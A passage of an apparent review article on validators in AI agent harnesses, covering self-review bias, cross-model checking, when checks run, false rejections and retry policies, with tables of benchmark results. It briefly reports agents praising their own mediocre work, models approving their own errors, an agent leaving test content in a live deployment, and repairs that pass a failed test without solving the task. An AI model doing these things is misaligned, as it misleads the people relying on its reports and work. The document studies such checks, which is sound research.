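Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Inertia to Objectivity*, looked for the same problem in agents that search the web. They collected 245 cases in which a query had returned irrelevant results, so the right move was to search again. In one version, the context showed that the model had issued the query itself. In the other, the same results appeared as outside information. Almost all the models did roughly 15–30% better in the second version. They call this effect inertia bias, meaning that after choosing a query, a plan or an intermediate conclusion, a model judges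 the consequences less objectively.

The proposed remedy, NIS-Agent, isolates two decisions from the agent's history: which search results to open, and whether the final answer is right. To check the answer, a validator extracts the main steps from the agent's record, arranges them in a chain, and checks each inference using only its premises. The agent receives the criticisms but can overrule them, so the validator is not a strict gate.

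With GPT-4o, this validator raised the score on GAIA, a set of 165 questions for general assistants, from 56.96% to 61.82%. That gain of eight questions does not show that isolation was the cause, because the comparison version had no validator and any useful check might have improved it. GPT-4o is also an old model. NIS-Agent scored 81.21% with the much newer DeepSeek V4 Pro, but the paper reports no GAIA result for that model without the validator.

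A second experiment replaced an ordinary step-by-step validator with the isolated one, so both versions had a check. On the 2025 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition, GPT-4.1's score rose from 35.3% to 68.7%. This is better evidence, but the new validator also examined each inference separately, which might have helped even if it had been given the full history.

Song more directly compared the same model's reviews in old and fresh contexts. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation text, each with five planted errors. The F1 score below combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported problems that matched a planted error.

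| Review | Planted errors found | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Same session, one review | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Fresh session with the original prompt | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Fresh session with the work only | 27.1% | 28.6% |

A review in a fresh session clearly beat a second review in the original session, but it did not significantly beat a single review in the original session. Song had claimed a significant advantage over the single review in the paper's first version, but withdrew the claim after discovering that most of the findings from one same-session run appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, which made it impossible to confirm that the model had produced them. All four methods missed more than 70% of the planted errors.

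*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a validator for coding agents should see the agent's transcript. It used seven recent coding models and about 30 tasks from each of Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Verified. The validator was always the cheaper model Qwen3.7-Plus, which started in a fresh context and could run its own tests. All four designs gave it the task and the agent's changes, and two also gave it the transcript. The table shows the average gain in percentage points over the same agents without a validator.

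| What guided the validator's checks | Transcript | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task only | Hidden | +6.9 | +6.6 |
| The task only | Shown | +9.5 | +3.9 |
| The task and the agent's claims | Hidden | +5.9 | +5.1 |
| The task and the agent's claims | Shown | +8.4 | +6.1 |

Showing the validator the agent's transcript helped on Terminal-Bench and had mixed effects on SWE-Bench Verified. On 18 visual tasks, such as building a playable game, human raters favored the designs that hid it. A transcript can mislead a validator, but it can also show which parts of the work the agent never tested. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues recommend leaving it out by default, partly because reading it raised the validator's cost by 29–43% on the coding tasks.

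### Does it help to use a different model?

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* tested 37 models as validators of their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from other families. Verifier gain, the accuracy of approved answers minus the accuracy of all answers, was smallest when models checked themselves and usually largest when they checked answers from other families. Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models, which were trained for reasoning, gained almost nothing from checking their own answers.

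One likely reason is that these models already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' answers and 73% of the DeepSeek models', compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. A separate call asking them to check again may therefore add little.

The three groups contain different answers, however, which probably exaggerates the benefit of crossing families. A strong model's own answers are mostly right, while the answers from other families include many by weaker models. A validator can add at most 10 percentage points to the accuracy of an agent that is right 90% of the time, but up to 60 for one that is right 40% of the time. The paper gives more convincing evidence in a separate analysis, where validators approved more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own.

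A validator's success also depends on how hard the errors are to spot. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 as validators on difficult mathematics. Gemini and GPT-5 both had the most trouble finding errors in Gemini's solutions, so those errors may have been harder to spot, rather than Gemini being biased towards its own work. All three validators found errors most easily in the solutions of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest model.

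Similarly, *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that weaker models, including GPT-3.5, fixed their own errors at 1.6–1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. The paper hypothesizes that strong models make fewer but deeper mistakes.

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations. Six small open models answered questions about medical images, and each model then judged the wrong answers of all six. Each judgment used a fresh context that did not reveal which model had written the answer. The statistical analysis adjusted for some validators being more lenient than others and some models' errors being easier to accept.

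All six models were still more likely to approve their own errors than those of others, with odds of approval 2.3 to 8.5 times higher, depending on the model. A model that approved half of others' wrong answers would approve 70–90% of comparable wrong answers of its own.

This probably happens because a model that misreads an image once tends to misread it the same way again. The agent's reasoning cannot be the cause, because the validator never saw it. When the models answered the questions again without seeing the earlier wrong answer, 79% of the new answers matched it or were compatible with it. Solving a problem twice with the same model is therefore a weak check. The effect may be smaller for larger models or for tasks without images.

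Jin and colleagues also reduced false acceptance with the same model by making it look for a specific fact that could prove the proposed answer wrong. Their method, MirageCheck, has the model produce a rival answer and turn the difference between the two answers into a neutral question about the image. A fresh call answers that question without seeing either answer, and another call decides which of the two the observation supports. The original approval stands only if the observation supports the original answer. False acceptance was 14.6 percentage points lower than with the best alternative that judged without seeing the proposed answer.

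Using a different model as the validator avoids the problem that a model is especially likely to miss its own errors. But the validator can still miss errors that models share, which also limited the panels of judges in the previous section. In the coding study by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, a validator from the agent's own family was not consistently worse. Averaged over the four designs, the Qwen validator raised results on Terminal-Bench by about 13 points for the two Qwen agents and 6 points for the other five. On SWE-Bench Verified, it raised them by 3 points for the Qwen agents and 7 for the others.

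The study also tested eight designs in which the agent had to recheck its own work before finishing. Their average gains ranged from 0.7 to 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench and from −0.5 to 6.2 on SWE-Bench Verified. The separate validator did better overall, with gains of 5.9–9.5 and 3.9–6.6 points respectively. No design used the agent's own model as a separate validator, so the difference could come from the other model, the fresh context or the tests the validator ran. A more capable validator is an unlikely explanation, since the validator cost less per token than six of the seven agents.

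Individual cases suggest that the tests mattered. In one task, an agent had to rewrite a COBOL program in Python, and its version passed all its own checks. The validator tried an input that made a number negative. The Python program wrote a minus sign, but the original did not, because its number field had no sign. The agent reproduced the failure, fixed it and passed the final grading. An agent can also do damage when it rechecks its own work. In another task, an agent tested a deployment by publishing test content, left the content in place and failed.

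### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

In a March 2026 engineering post, Anthropic describes a harness that builds whole applications from a prompt of one to four sentences. A planner expands the prompt into a specification, a generator writes the code, and a validator (the "evaluator" in the post) tests the result. All three roles used Claude, so the validator was a separate agent running the same model as the generator.

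The author split the roles because agents confidently praised their own work even when it was mediocre. This was most obvious in visual design, where no program can test whether a layout looks good. According to the post, making a standalone validator skeptical is much easier than making a generator critical of its own work.

The separate validator was still lenient. "Out of the box, Claude is a poor QA [quality assurance] agent," the author writes. In early runs, the validator found real problems, then reasoned that they were minor and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs.

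The author tuned the validator over several rounds by reading its logs, looking for verdicts that seemed wrong, and rewriting its prompt. For visual design, the author also supplied examples with detailed scores. The validator used a browser tool to click through the running application as a user would, and the work failed if any criterion scored below a fixed minimum. Before each stage of the build, the generator and the validator agreed on what they would test. One stage had 27 criteria.

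The first test was a program for making retro video games, built with Claude Opus 4.5. The full harness cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent. According to a summary by the software company Nextpoint, the harness took six hours and cost $200, while the single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9. In the single agent's version, characters did not respond to the controls. The harness's version was playable, though it still had bugs.

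This comparison does not show how much the validator contributed, because each system was run only once and the planner had also expanded the request into 16 features. The author tuned the validator to match their own judgment and does not report how often it wrongly accepted or rejected work.

Some parts of the harness became unnecessary as models improved. An earlier harness periodically restarted the agent with a clean context, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up early as its context filled. The author dropped these restarts with Opus 4.5. With Opus 4.6, the author also stopped dividing the build into stages and moved the validator to the end of the build. The planner stayed, because without it the generator built applications with fewer features.

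The simplified harness built a music production program in about four hours for $124. The validator still found important gaps, including a record button that captured no sound and audio clips that users could not move. But on tasks Opus 4.6 could already do reliably alone, the author found the validator unnecessary overhead.

### When the agent is too pessimistic

An agent may also report failure when its work is fine. *RADAgent* (Guo, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) processes DNA sequencing data in 16 steps, using an open 30-billion-parameter model on a local server. After each step, ordinary code checks whether the expected files exist, contain data and have the right basic structure. If they do, the harness marks the step as successful, even if the model reported failure.

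In 16 runs covering 169 step executions, this program check overrode the agent 15 times. In nine cases, the model had reported failure although the files passed the check. In the other six, it had completed the work but continued until it reached the tool-call limit. Without the check, the harness would have repeated these steps or stopped. Guo and colleagues estimate that the overrides saved about 4.6 hours of computing time.

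An override of this kind is only as reliable as the program check behind it, which caught 39 of 87 planted faults (45%). The check tests whether a file looks complete, not whether its numbers are right. The conclusion that the 15 overridden steps had valid outputs rests on the same check, so some of those files could contain errors. A comparison with stored reference results caught all 12 files with a valid structure but wrong numbers, but it requires a known correct result, which is rarely available for new data.

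### Which separation does the evidence support?

The findings best support giving the validator outside evidence. Replacing GPT-4's verdict with a program's turned losses into gains on three tasks and increased the gain on the fourth. In the newer coding examples, the validator ran the software and found failures that the agent had missed. But the evidence must show whether the actual requirement is met, or the validator will approve files that are complete but wrong.

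The case for a different model is weaker but still good. The medical study shows that a model can favor its own errors even in a fresh context, and a different model does not have that weakness. A fresh context alone has the least consistent support, since it helped in some tests and made little difference in others. It is easy to try, particularly after a long session, but a team that can make only one improvement should probably have its validator run the work before adding a second model to read it.

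## Where in the loop should the check happen?

A validator can run before an action, after each step or once at the end, and its timing determines which mistakes it can prevent. In the retail study by Zhang and colleagues, the final check rejected 83 wrong runs, but any refund or cancellation the agent had already made, which a check before the action could have stopped, stayed in the database.

A later check can catch errors that an earlier one would miss. In the kettle example from the first section, the agent never called the tool that creates a return, so a pre-action check would have had no call to inspect. The final check of the returns table caught the omission.

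A harness can also check a complete plan before the agent acts. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) treats this separately from checks on single actions.

| When the validator runs | What a rejection can prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first action, on the whole plan | Every action in the plan | The plan may not fit what the agent learns later |
| Before an action | That action | An omitted action triggers no check |
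| After a step | Later steps that build on the mistake | The step has already taken effect |
| At the end | Delivery of a wrong result | Earlier actions remain in place |

### When a final rejection comes too late

*Look Before You Leap* (2026) argues for checking before an action because a refused call leaves everything unchanged, so the agent can try again. The paper focuses mainly on calls that run without an error but do the wrong thing. Suppose an agent asks an editing tool to insert text after line 12, but the file has changed since the agent read it. The text ends up in the wrong place, and a later test may not cover that part of the file.

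Direct comparisons of timing are rare. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) tested a model judge on agents that operate websites and desktop software. The judge ran either when the agent wanted to stop or every five steps. Both schedules helped substantially with the paper's improved judging method, and checking every five steps worked slightly better. The paper presents this only as initial evidence.

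### False rejections add up

If a validator wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps and its errors are independent, a run of ten correct steps passes every check with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The other 40% of correct runs are falsely rejected at least once, compared with 5% if the validator runs only once. With *n* checks and a false rejection rate of *r* per check, the share of correct runs falsely rejected at least once is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*.

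| Checks per run | 5% false rejection per check | 1% false rejection per check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |

To keep the chance of at least one false rejection at 5% in a run with ten checks, each check could wrongly reject only about 0.5% of correct steps. That chance is lower if the false rejections cluster in the same runs.

The effect of false rejections depends on what the harness does next. If it stops the run at the first rejection, it loses 40% of the correct runs. If it lets the agent propose the step again and the second verdict is independent of the first, only 2.5% of correct runs have a step rejected twice. But a validator given nearly the same call will often repeat its verdict, and the agent may replace a correct step with a wrong one when it retries.

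*E-valuator* limits false rejections over the whole run instead of at each step. It converts the validator's scores so far into a measure of how strongly they point to failure. It then takes a set of successful runs, records the highest value each one reached at any step, and sets the threshold so that few of them exceed it. In a test on HotpotQA with false rejections limited to 40%, the method flagged 31% of successful runs and 78% of failed ones. Using the validator's raw scores with a nominal cutoff of 40% flagged 84% of failed runs, but also 60% of successful ones. The method needs labelled data, and with the paper's settings, a limit of 5% requires at least 116 successful runs.

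A simpler remedy is to check fewer steps, such as only those that are hard to undo.

### JevAct

*Think Before You Act* (October 2026) presents JevAct, a harness that checks only two kinds of proposal, write calls and hand-offs. A write call changes data, for example by booking or cancelling a flight. A hand-off ends the agent's attempt, either by transferring the customer to a person or by telling them that nothing more can be done.

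The preparation happens once for each domain. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the company's policy and writes three things for each write tool:

- Yes/no questions about the proposed call, such as whether the customer explicitly confirmed the cancellation. The airline policy produced 86 questions for six tools.
- A rule that combines the answers. The airline allows a cancellation if any one of four conditions holds, which a list of separate requirements could not express.
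- A Python function that calculates what the records can establish, such as the hours since booking or the number of free bags.

The developers then reduce false rejections in two ways. They show Claude examples of calls that its code rejected in old runs and ask it to fix any bugs. On held-out airline tasks, this cut the code's rejection rate for correct write calls from 11.3% to 1.4%. They also drop any question that flags more than 10% of a tool's logged calls, because they assume real violations are rare. This removed 17 of the 86 airline questions.

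When the agent proposes a write call, the harness holds it back and runs the check:

1. The Python function looks for violations in the tool records.
2. A model called Kev-27B answers the questions. It returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. An answer counts as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 0.05 or less, and otherwise it counts as "yes".
3. The harness rejects the call if the function found a violation or the answers do not satisfy the rule.

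After a rejection, the agent receives feedback naming the failed requirements, then makes a new proposal. The harness discards the rejected call, and the feedback lasts only for that attempt, so old feedback does not fill the context. The agent gets at most two revisions per write call, after which the harness executes the agent's next proposal without checking it.

The 0.05 threshold sets a very high bar for rejection. On 260 labelled airline write calls, the judge's questions led to rejecting only 2 of 159 correct calls (1.3%), but also only 32 of 101 wrong ones. Lowering the bar would not catch every wrong call, because 42 of them failed none of the compiled questions. The paper attributes this to the questions encoding the policy rather than the customer's request, so a call can comply with the policy without being what the customer wanted.

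The hand-off check uses a checklist of troubleshooting steps. It rejects a hand-off if the customer's problem requires a step that is still open, and it allows one revision. A condition that nobody has discussed does not count as ruled out. For example, if a customer has no mobile data and nobody has asked whether they are travelling, the agent must ask before handing off the case.

### JevAct's results

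The study compared JevAct with a plain ReAct loop that used the same agent model, running each task three times. The table shows the average change in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Agents | Solved in at least one run | Solved in all three runs | Agents that improved in all-three success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench Telecom | 8 | +16.0 | +16.9 | 8 |
| tau2-bench Airline | 6 | +5.0 | +3.0 | 4 |
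| BFCL (function calls over several turns) | 9 | +0.5 | +3.2 | 9 |

On Telecom, the share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 solved in all three runs rose from 39.5% to 80.7% with the gate. Even Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest agent without the gate, improved from 74.6% to 82.5%. Agents on these tasks often fail by giving up too early, which the hand-off check is meant to prevent.

On Airline, two of the six agents became less reliable. The researchers had switched off the hand-off check there because it flagged 26% of hand-offs in successful runs. It likely flagged so many because giving up is often correct in this domain, where 24 of the 50 tasks require the agent to refuse a request.

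BFCL has no written policy, so JevAct used two generic checks, one of which tested whether the customer had requested the action. All nine agents became more consistent, but the number of tasks solved at least once fell for five.

The Telecom result is less reliable than its size suggests. The gain disappeared when gpt-oss-120b played the customer instead of GPT-4.1, with the rate of success in all three runs changing by −1.8 points (95% interval −7.9 to +4.4). The developers had also decided which checklist steps to drop using runs of 74 of the 114 Telecom tasks, and they revised the checklist after reviewing results. Replacing Kev-27B with the smaller Kev-9B raised Opus 4.6 from 80.7% to 97.4%, but the two judges gave the same verdict on 97% of 609 hand-offs, so the increase is hard to attribute to the quality of their verdicts.

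### The verdict or the second chance?

A gate gives the agent another chance to think, which might help even if the verdicts were worthless. The JevAct study tested this with a placebo that rejected every write call once, whether or not the call was correct. The table shows one run of the Airline tasks with GPT-4.1 as the agent.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No gate | 50.0% |
| Placebo | 50.0% |
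| Judge's questions only | 57.1% |
| Program checks only | 68.0% |
| Full gate | 72.0% |

The program checks account for most of the gain. The difference between them and the full gate is two tasks, too few to show that the questions add anything. The placebo rejected one call per task on average, so these runs contain only about one write call each. With so few calls, false rejections have little chance to add up.

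In a larger test, with three runs per task and gpt-oss-120b as the customer, the placebo again did little for GPT-4.1. It raised success in all three runs from 26% to 28%, while the full gate raised it to 40%. With gpt-oss-120b as the agent, however, the placebo raised success from 32% to 42%, as much as the full gate did, and so did random rejections at the gate's usual rate. For that agent, the second chance explains the whole measured gain. The main results compare the complete harness with no gate, so they cannot separate the effect of the check from the effect of a second chance.

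### Mistakes without a write call

A check on write calls misses procedural mistakes made elsewhere. In Telecom, the agent often guides customers through changes on their own phones, so it can skip a required step without calling a write tool.

*PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) puts a model judge before every write call. On Airline, the share of tasks solved in all four runs rose from 46% to 58% for GPT-5.4, from 72% to 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 48% to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Existing program checks that used only the call's arguments lowered Sonnet's result to 58%, because they blocked legitimate changes. The judge also needed the conversation. Without it, the judge approved no changes in 104 runs of tasks that required one.

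*PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), a later paper by the same team, moves the check to after each customer message, before the agent responds. The validator follows a workflow graph compiled from the policy, tracks how far each request has progressed and gives the agent the next step. If the agent attempts a write call too early, the harness blocks it once. The table shows the share of tasks that GPT-5.4 solved in all four runs.

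| System | When the validator runs | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Never | 46.0% | 59.6% | 19.3% |
| PolicyGuard | Before each write call | 58.0% | 60.5% | 20.2% |
| PolicyGuide | At each customer turn | 62.0% | 61.4% | 61.4% |

The large difference appears only in Telecom, where 54% of the policy's requirements prescribe an order of steps, compared with less than 5% in the other two domains.

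PolicyGuide's gain over PolicyGuard required both frequent checks and an explicit record of the procedure. On a subset of 40 Telecom tasks, PolicyGuide solved 67.5% in all four runs, compared with 32.5% for PolicyGuard. A version that kept the checks at each customer turn but replaced the graph with the plain policy text solved 35.0%, only one task more than PolicyGuard. Giving the graph to the agent without a separate validator also produced 32.5%.

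### Checking every step

Most steps in research tasks are searches, which change no records, so a false rejection wastes little more than an extra model call. *Co-ReAct* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) checks every planned search or page visit. Before each step, a specially trained model writes a short rubric with weighted criteria for what the agent should do next. The agent reads the rubric and proposes an action, and a separate model call scores the action before it runs. If the action meets criteria worth 60% of the total weight or less, the agent gets the feedback and one retry.

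In one example, the agent was asked how DepthCrafter, a system that estimates depth in videos, differs from earlier systems. It planned another keyword search, but the plan was rejected because the rubric called for opening the original paper. The agent then opened the paper and found that DepthCrafter builds on an existing video model. The plain ReAct agent had answered that DepthCrafter was trained from scratch.

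On SQA-CS-V2, a set of scientific questions that require cited answers, the average score rose from 72.8 to 74.8 with the small model Qwen3-8B as the agent, and from 72.7 to 76.1 with Qwen3-14B. On DeepResearchBench, which tests long research reports, the score rose by 0.8 points with Qwen3-8B and 2.7 points with Qwen3-14B.

Most of the gain on SQA-CS-V2 with the smaller agent came from showing it the rubric. Doing this without checking the agent's proposals gave 74.1, and the check and retry added only 0.7 points. With rubrics from an untrained model, the full loop scored 72.4, slightly below the agent with no rubric or check. The validator rejected 159 of 743 steps (21.4%), or about 1.6 per question. The paper calls this rate well calibrated, but the individual steps have no ground truth, so nobody knows how many rejections were correct.

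Frequent intervention can also do serious harm. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small model to predict during a run whether the agent would fail. Its predictions were very good, with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the harness either undid the last action and let the agent retry, or kept the action and added a warning.

On HotpotQA, none of these interventions improved any of the three agents. MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 64.0% to at most 38.5%. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps of runs that would otherwise have succeeded immediately. The agent abandoned a correct answer, started unnecessary searches and triggered more warnings.

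The effect depends on how often an intervention rescues a failing run and how often it ruins a good one. If *p* is the base success rate, *g* the share of failing tasks that intervention rescues and *d* the share of successful tasks that it ruins, then

```
change in success rate = (1 − p) × g − p × d
```

In a pilot on ALFWorld, a household game, Qwen-3-8B succeeded in 10.7% of runs without intervention. Intervening turned about 12% of the failing runs into successes and about 56% of the successful runs into failures, a net gain of 4.7 percentage points. At the same rates, an agent that succeeds 60% of the time would lose about 29 points.

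Better predictions of failure would not have helped much. On HotpotQA, intervening only in runs that were going to fail would have raised success by 4–8 points, whereas running each task twice and always picking the better result would have added 7–11. Vasudev and colleagues mostly used a generic warning, so the experiment does not rule out more specific gates such as JevAct, which identifies the requirement that a call violates. When they replaced the warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model, Qwen-3-8B did better than with the warning, but MiniMax-M2.1 did even worse.

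One compromise is to check work just before the agent stores something that later steps will rely on. *Vestrum* (2026) describes an automated search over harness designs, which could place checks anywhere in a run. The checks it kept inspected notes, rules or file edits before the agent committed to them. Switching these checks off lowered the score from 70.8 to 64.1 on one benchmark and from 75.1% to 73.2% on another. On a third, the search tried a validator that reviewed and rewrote finished answers, changing 82 of 120, of which it repaired 5 and broke 9. This is evidence against letting a final validator rewrite answers, but not against using one that only approves or rejects them.

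### Checking the plan before any action

Checking a complete plan could prevent mistakes without interrupting the agent later. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with agents that plan first and then act in a ReAct loop. A model judge checks whether the planned tools exist, their arguments are valid and each step will have the information it needs. The agent can submit up to five candidate plans.

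The study measured task success and the share of runs in which every tool call was executable. A call is executable if the tool accepts it in the current state, even if it refunds the wrong order. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4.

| Benchmark | Measure | No plan | Unchecked plan | Checked plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | All calls executable | 69% | 47% | 94% |
| BFCL | Task success | 61% | 94% | 94% |
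| ToolSandbox | All calls executable | 74% | 48% | 94% |
| ToolSandbox | Task success | 59% | 69% | 63% |
| tau3-bench | All calls executable | 95% | 93% | 93% |
| tau3-bench | Task success | 43% | 51% | 46% |

Checking the plan nearly doubled the share of runs without an invalid call in tests on BFCL and ToolSandbox, a benchmark of tools whose results depend on earlier calls. Two other agent models showed larger gains. Task success changed much less, because agents with unchecked plans often recovered after a tool refused a call. With Llama-4 Maverick on BFCL, 138 of the 148 successful runs included an invalid call before they succeeded.

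This advantage did not carry over consistently to the airline and retail tasks of tau3-bench, the successor to tau2-bench. Compared with an unchecked plan, the checked plan slightly raised the share of fully executable runs for GPT-4.1, lowered it for Llama-4 and left it unchanged for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 had little room to improve because it rarely made invalid calls.

These comparisons hold the agent model, tasks and tools fixed, but the checked version adds revision and extra computation as well as the check, so they measure the combined effect of all three. A follow-up on the 164 airline and retail tasks gave GPT-5.4 the same initial plan in every condition and varied the validator and the number of candidate plans. The changes below are in percentage points relative to new runs using the unchecked plan.

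| Validator | Candidate plans allowed | All calls executable | Task success | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | −0.6 | −1.2 | +43 s |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | +0.6 | 0.0 | +177 s |
| GPT-4.1 | 5 | 0.0 | −8.5 | +31 s |
| None, but the agent is told that the plan was accepted | – | 0.0 | −7.3 | −3 s |

No version clearly changed the share of fully executable runs, since every 95% interval included zero. All versions shared the same initial plan, so a lucky first draft cannot explain any difference. However, each condition ran only once per task, and the design cannot separate the effect of the check from that of the extra computation. The last row also changes the agent's instructions, so it does not isolate the effect of removing the validator. The drop in task success in that row (95% interval from −14.0 to −1.2) suggests that calling a plan accepted can itself do harm, perhaps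 because the agent then follows it too closely.

Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that plans in customer service become outdated because the customer's replies and changes to the records alter what the agent should do. A pre-action check avoids this problem because it evaluates each call using everything the agent has learned by then.

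## After a rejection, is it better to repair or to start again?

After a rejection, a harness can follow one of two policies. Under repair, it returns the rejected work to the agent with a diagnosis and asks for a corrected version. Under redraw, it gives the agent the original task again, without the rejected work or the diagnosis.

Repair keeps the correct parts of the attempt, but the old attempt may also lead the agent to repeat its mistake. Redraw avoids that risk but discards the correct parts. It also requires undoing whatever the attempt changed, which is easy for a piece of code but may be impossible for a refund. The success formula given earlier assumes redraw, and Stechly and colleagues showed with GPT-4 that simply asking again can work well when the validator is reliable.

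### One redraw against one repair

*Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* compared the two policies on Ornith 1.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B, two models small enough to run on a personal computer. The 72 tasks consisted of 40 Python problems, 16 database queries and 16 shell commands. Each model answered every task once, and a set of public checks approved or rejected the answer. For each rejected answer, the model made one fresh attempt (a redraw) and, separately, one repair, so both policies started from the same first answers. Hidden final tests determined which answers were correct.

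| | Ornith | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with a single answer | 37 of 72 (51.4%) | 40 of 72 (55.6%) |
| Correct with one redraw after a rejection | 43 of 72 (59.7%) | 45 of 72 (62.5%) |
| Correct with one repair after a rejection | 38 of 72 (52.8%) | 46 of 72 (63.9%) |
| First answers rejected | 18 | 23 |
| Rejected tasks that the redraw solved | 6 | 5 |
| Rejected tasks that the repair solved | 1 | 6 |

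None of the four planned comparisons (redraw against a single answer and repair against redraw, for each model) was significant after correction for multiple testing. The smallest adjusted p-value was 0.125.

The gains over a single answer are also weak evidence about which kind of retry is better. The public checks never rejected a correct answer here, so a retry could only replace a wrong one and could not lower the score. In the direct comparison, redraw solved every Ornith task that repair solved, plus five more. For Gemma, repair solved three tasks that redraw did not, and redraw solved two that repair did not.

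Ornith's repairs were also more likely than its redraws to pass the validator while still being wrong. The public checks approved six of its 18 repairs, five of which were wrong, and nine of its 18 redraws, three of which were wrong. A repair aimed at a failed test may make the program pass that test without solving the task. However, the counts are small, and Gemma shows no such difference. The repair prompt contained both the old answer and the diagnosis, so the study cannot show which of the two mattered.

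### The limit for perfect retries

The public checks wrongly approved 17 of Ornith's first answers and nine of Gemma's. Because an approval ends the loop, those tasks stay wrong even if every retry succeeds, which limits the share of correct results:

```
limit = 1 − (wrongly approved first answers / all tasks)

Ornith: 1 − 17/72 = 76.4%
Gemma:  1 −  9/72 = 87.5%
```

The total of 25 false acceptances given earlier for Ornith (Gemma had 11) also counts retries, which do not enter the limit.

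The limit is generous because it assumes that every retry is correct. If retries were only as good as first answers and all tasks were equally hard, the limit would be the share of approved first answers that were correct, which is 37 out of 54 (69%) for Ornith and 40 out of 49 (82%) for Gemma.

For Ornith, the choice between redraw and repair affected five tasks, whereas 17 were lost because the validator approved a wrong first answer. Nine of those 17 were Python problems whose descriptions contained no runnable example, so the public check tested little more than whether the program loaded and defined the right function. Better tests for those problems could have helped more than any change to the retry policy.

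### The context contamination model

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, argues that harnesses should clear the context before a retry. In Yang's model, an attempt consists of *T* steps, all of which must succeed. Each step fails with probability ε₀ in the first attempt. If the attempt fails, its transcript stays in the context and raises the error rate of later steps to ε₁. An attempt therefore succeeds with probability *p*₀ = (1 − ε₀)^*T* at first and with the lower probability *p*₁ = (1 − ε₁)^*T* after any failure. The chance of success within *K* attempts is

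```
P(success within K attempts) = p0 + (1 − p0) × [1 − (1 − p1)^(K − 1)]
```

The first term covers success on the first attempt. The second covers cases where that attempt fails but at least one of the remaining *K* − 1 succeeds. If *p*₁ equals *p*₀, the formula reduces to ordinary independent attempts. The model has no false acceptances, so every success counts and every failure leads to a retry.

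Yang fitted the formula to results that the company Verdent AI had published for its coding agent on SWE-bench Verified. The agent resolved 76.1% of issues in one attempt and 81.2% within three. Independent attempts would have reached 98.6%. Setting *p*₀ to 0.761 and solving for the other parameter gives

```
p1 = 1 − √(1 − (0.812 − 0.761) / (1 − 0.761)) = 0.113
```

On this reading, a failed attempt in the context lowers the next attempt's chance of success from 76% to 11%. Assuming eight steps per attempt, Yang calculates that the error rate per step rises by a factor of 7.1. With only one step per attempt, the factor would be 3.7.

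### Contamination or harder tasks?

The fitting error below 0.001 that Yang reports doesn't test the model, because Yang fitted the formula's one free parameter to a single number and the formula would have matched almost any result. It is also unclear from the vendor's description, "three consecutive attempts on the same issue", whether the failed attempts stayed in the context.

Differences in task difficulty would produce the same pattern without any contamination. Suppose that, on every attempt, the agent has a 94% chance of solving any given issue in 81% of the set, and no chance of solving the other 19%. It would then resolve 76% of all issues in one attempt and 81% within three, as Verdent reported. As in the earlier retail example, most of the tasks left after the first attempt are hard.

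Yang's own data include two agents that started every attempt afresh, so earlier failures could not have contaminated later ones. USEagent resolved 33.2% of issues in one attempt and 49.5% within five, and OpenHands resolved 26.8% and 44.1%. Both five-attempt rates are lower than they would be if attempts were independent, which Yang attributes to differences in difficulty among the issues. But fitting the contamination formula to these results gives a *p*₁ of about 0.07 for both agents, which would wrongly indicate severe contamination.

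The paper's claim that clearing the context always helps follows directly from its assumption that *p*₁ is lower than *p*₀. Its estimate of the benefit is also implausible. If clean retries raised Verdent's result to 98.6%, its agent would resolve more issues than the 175 systems in Iyengar's data combined, which resolved 94.8% (474 of 500).

To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to retry each failed task twice from the original environment, once with the failed attempt in the context and once without it. Any difference in success rate between the two sets of retries would be the effect of the context. The gap between the success rates of first attempts and of retries without the failed attempt would show how much harder the remaining tasks are.

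### Retrying the same failures

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* A coding agent using gpt-5.4-mini made six attempts at each of 75 real Python bugs. It succeeded in 268 of 449 valid attempts, or 60%. The researchers then retried each of the 181 failures under five conditions, starting each retry from the original files. The last column of the table counts only retries that also broke no other test in the project.

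| What the retry received | Fixed the bug | Fixed it and broke no other test |
|---|---|---|
| The original task only | 29.8% | 28.2% |
| A shortened transcript of the failure | 39.2% | 33.1% |
| A lesson the model wrote from that transcript | 37.2% | 35.6% |
| A program's digest of the test results | 35.4% | 30.4% |
| The lesson and the digest | 39.8% | 30.9% |

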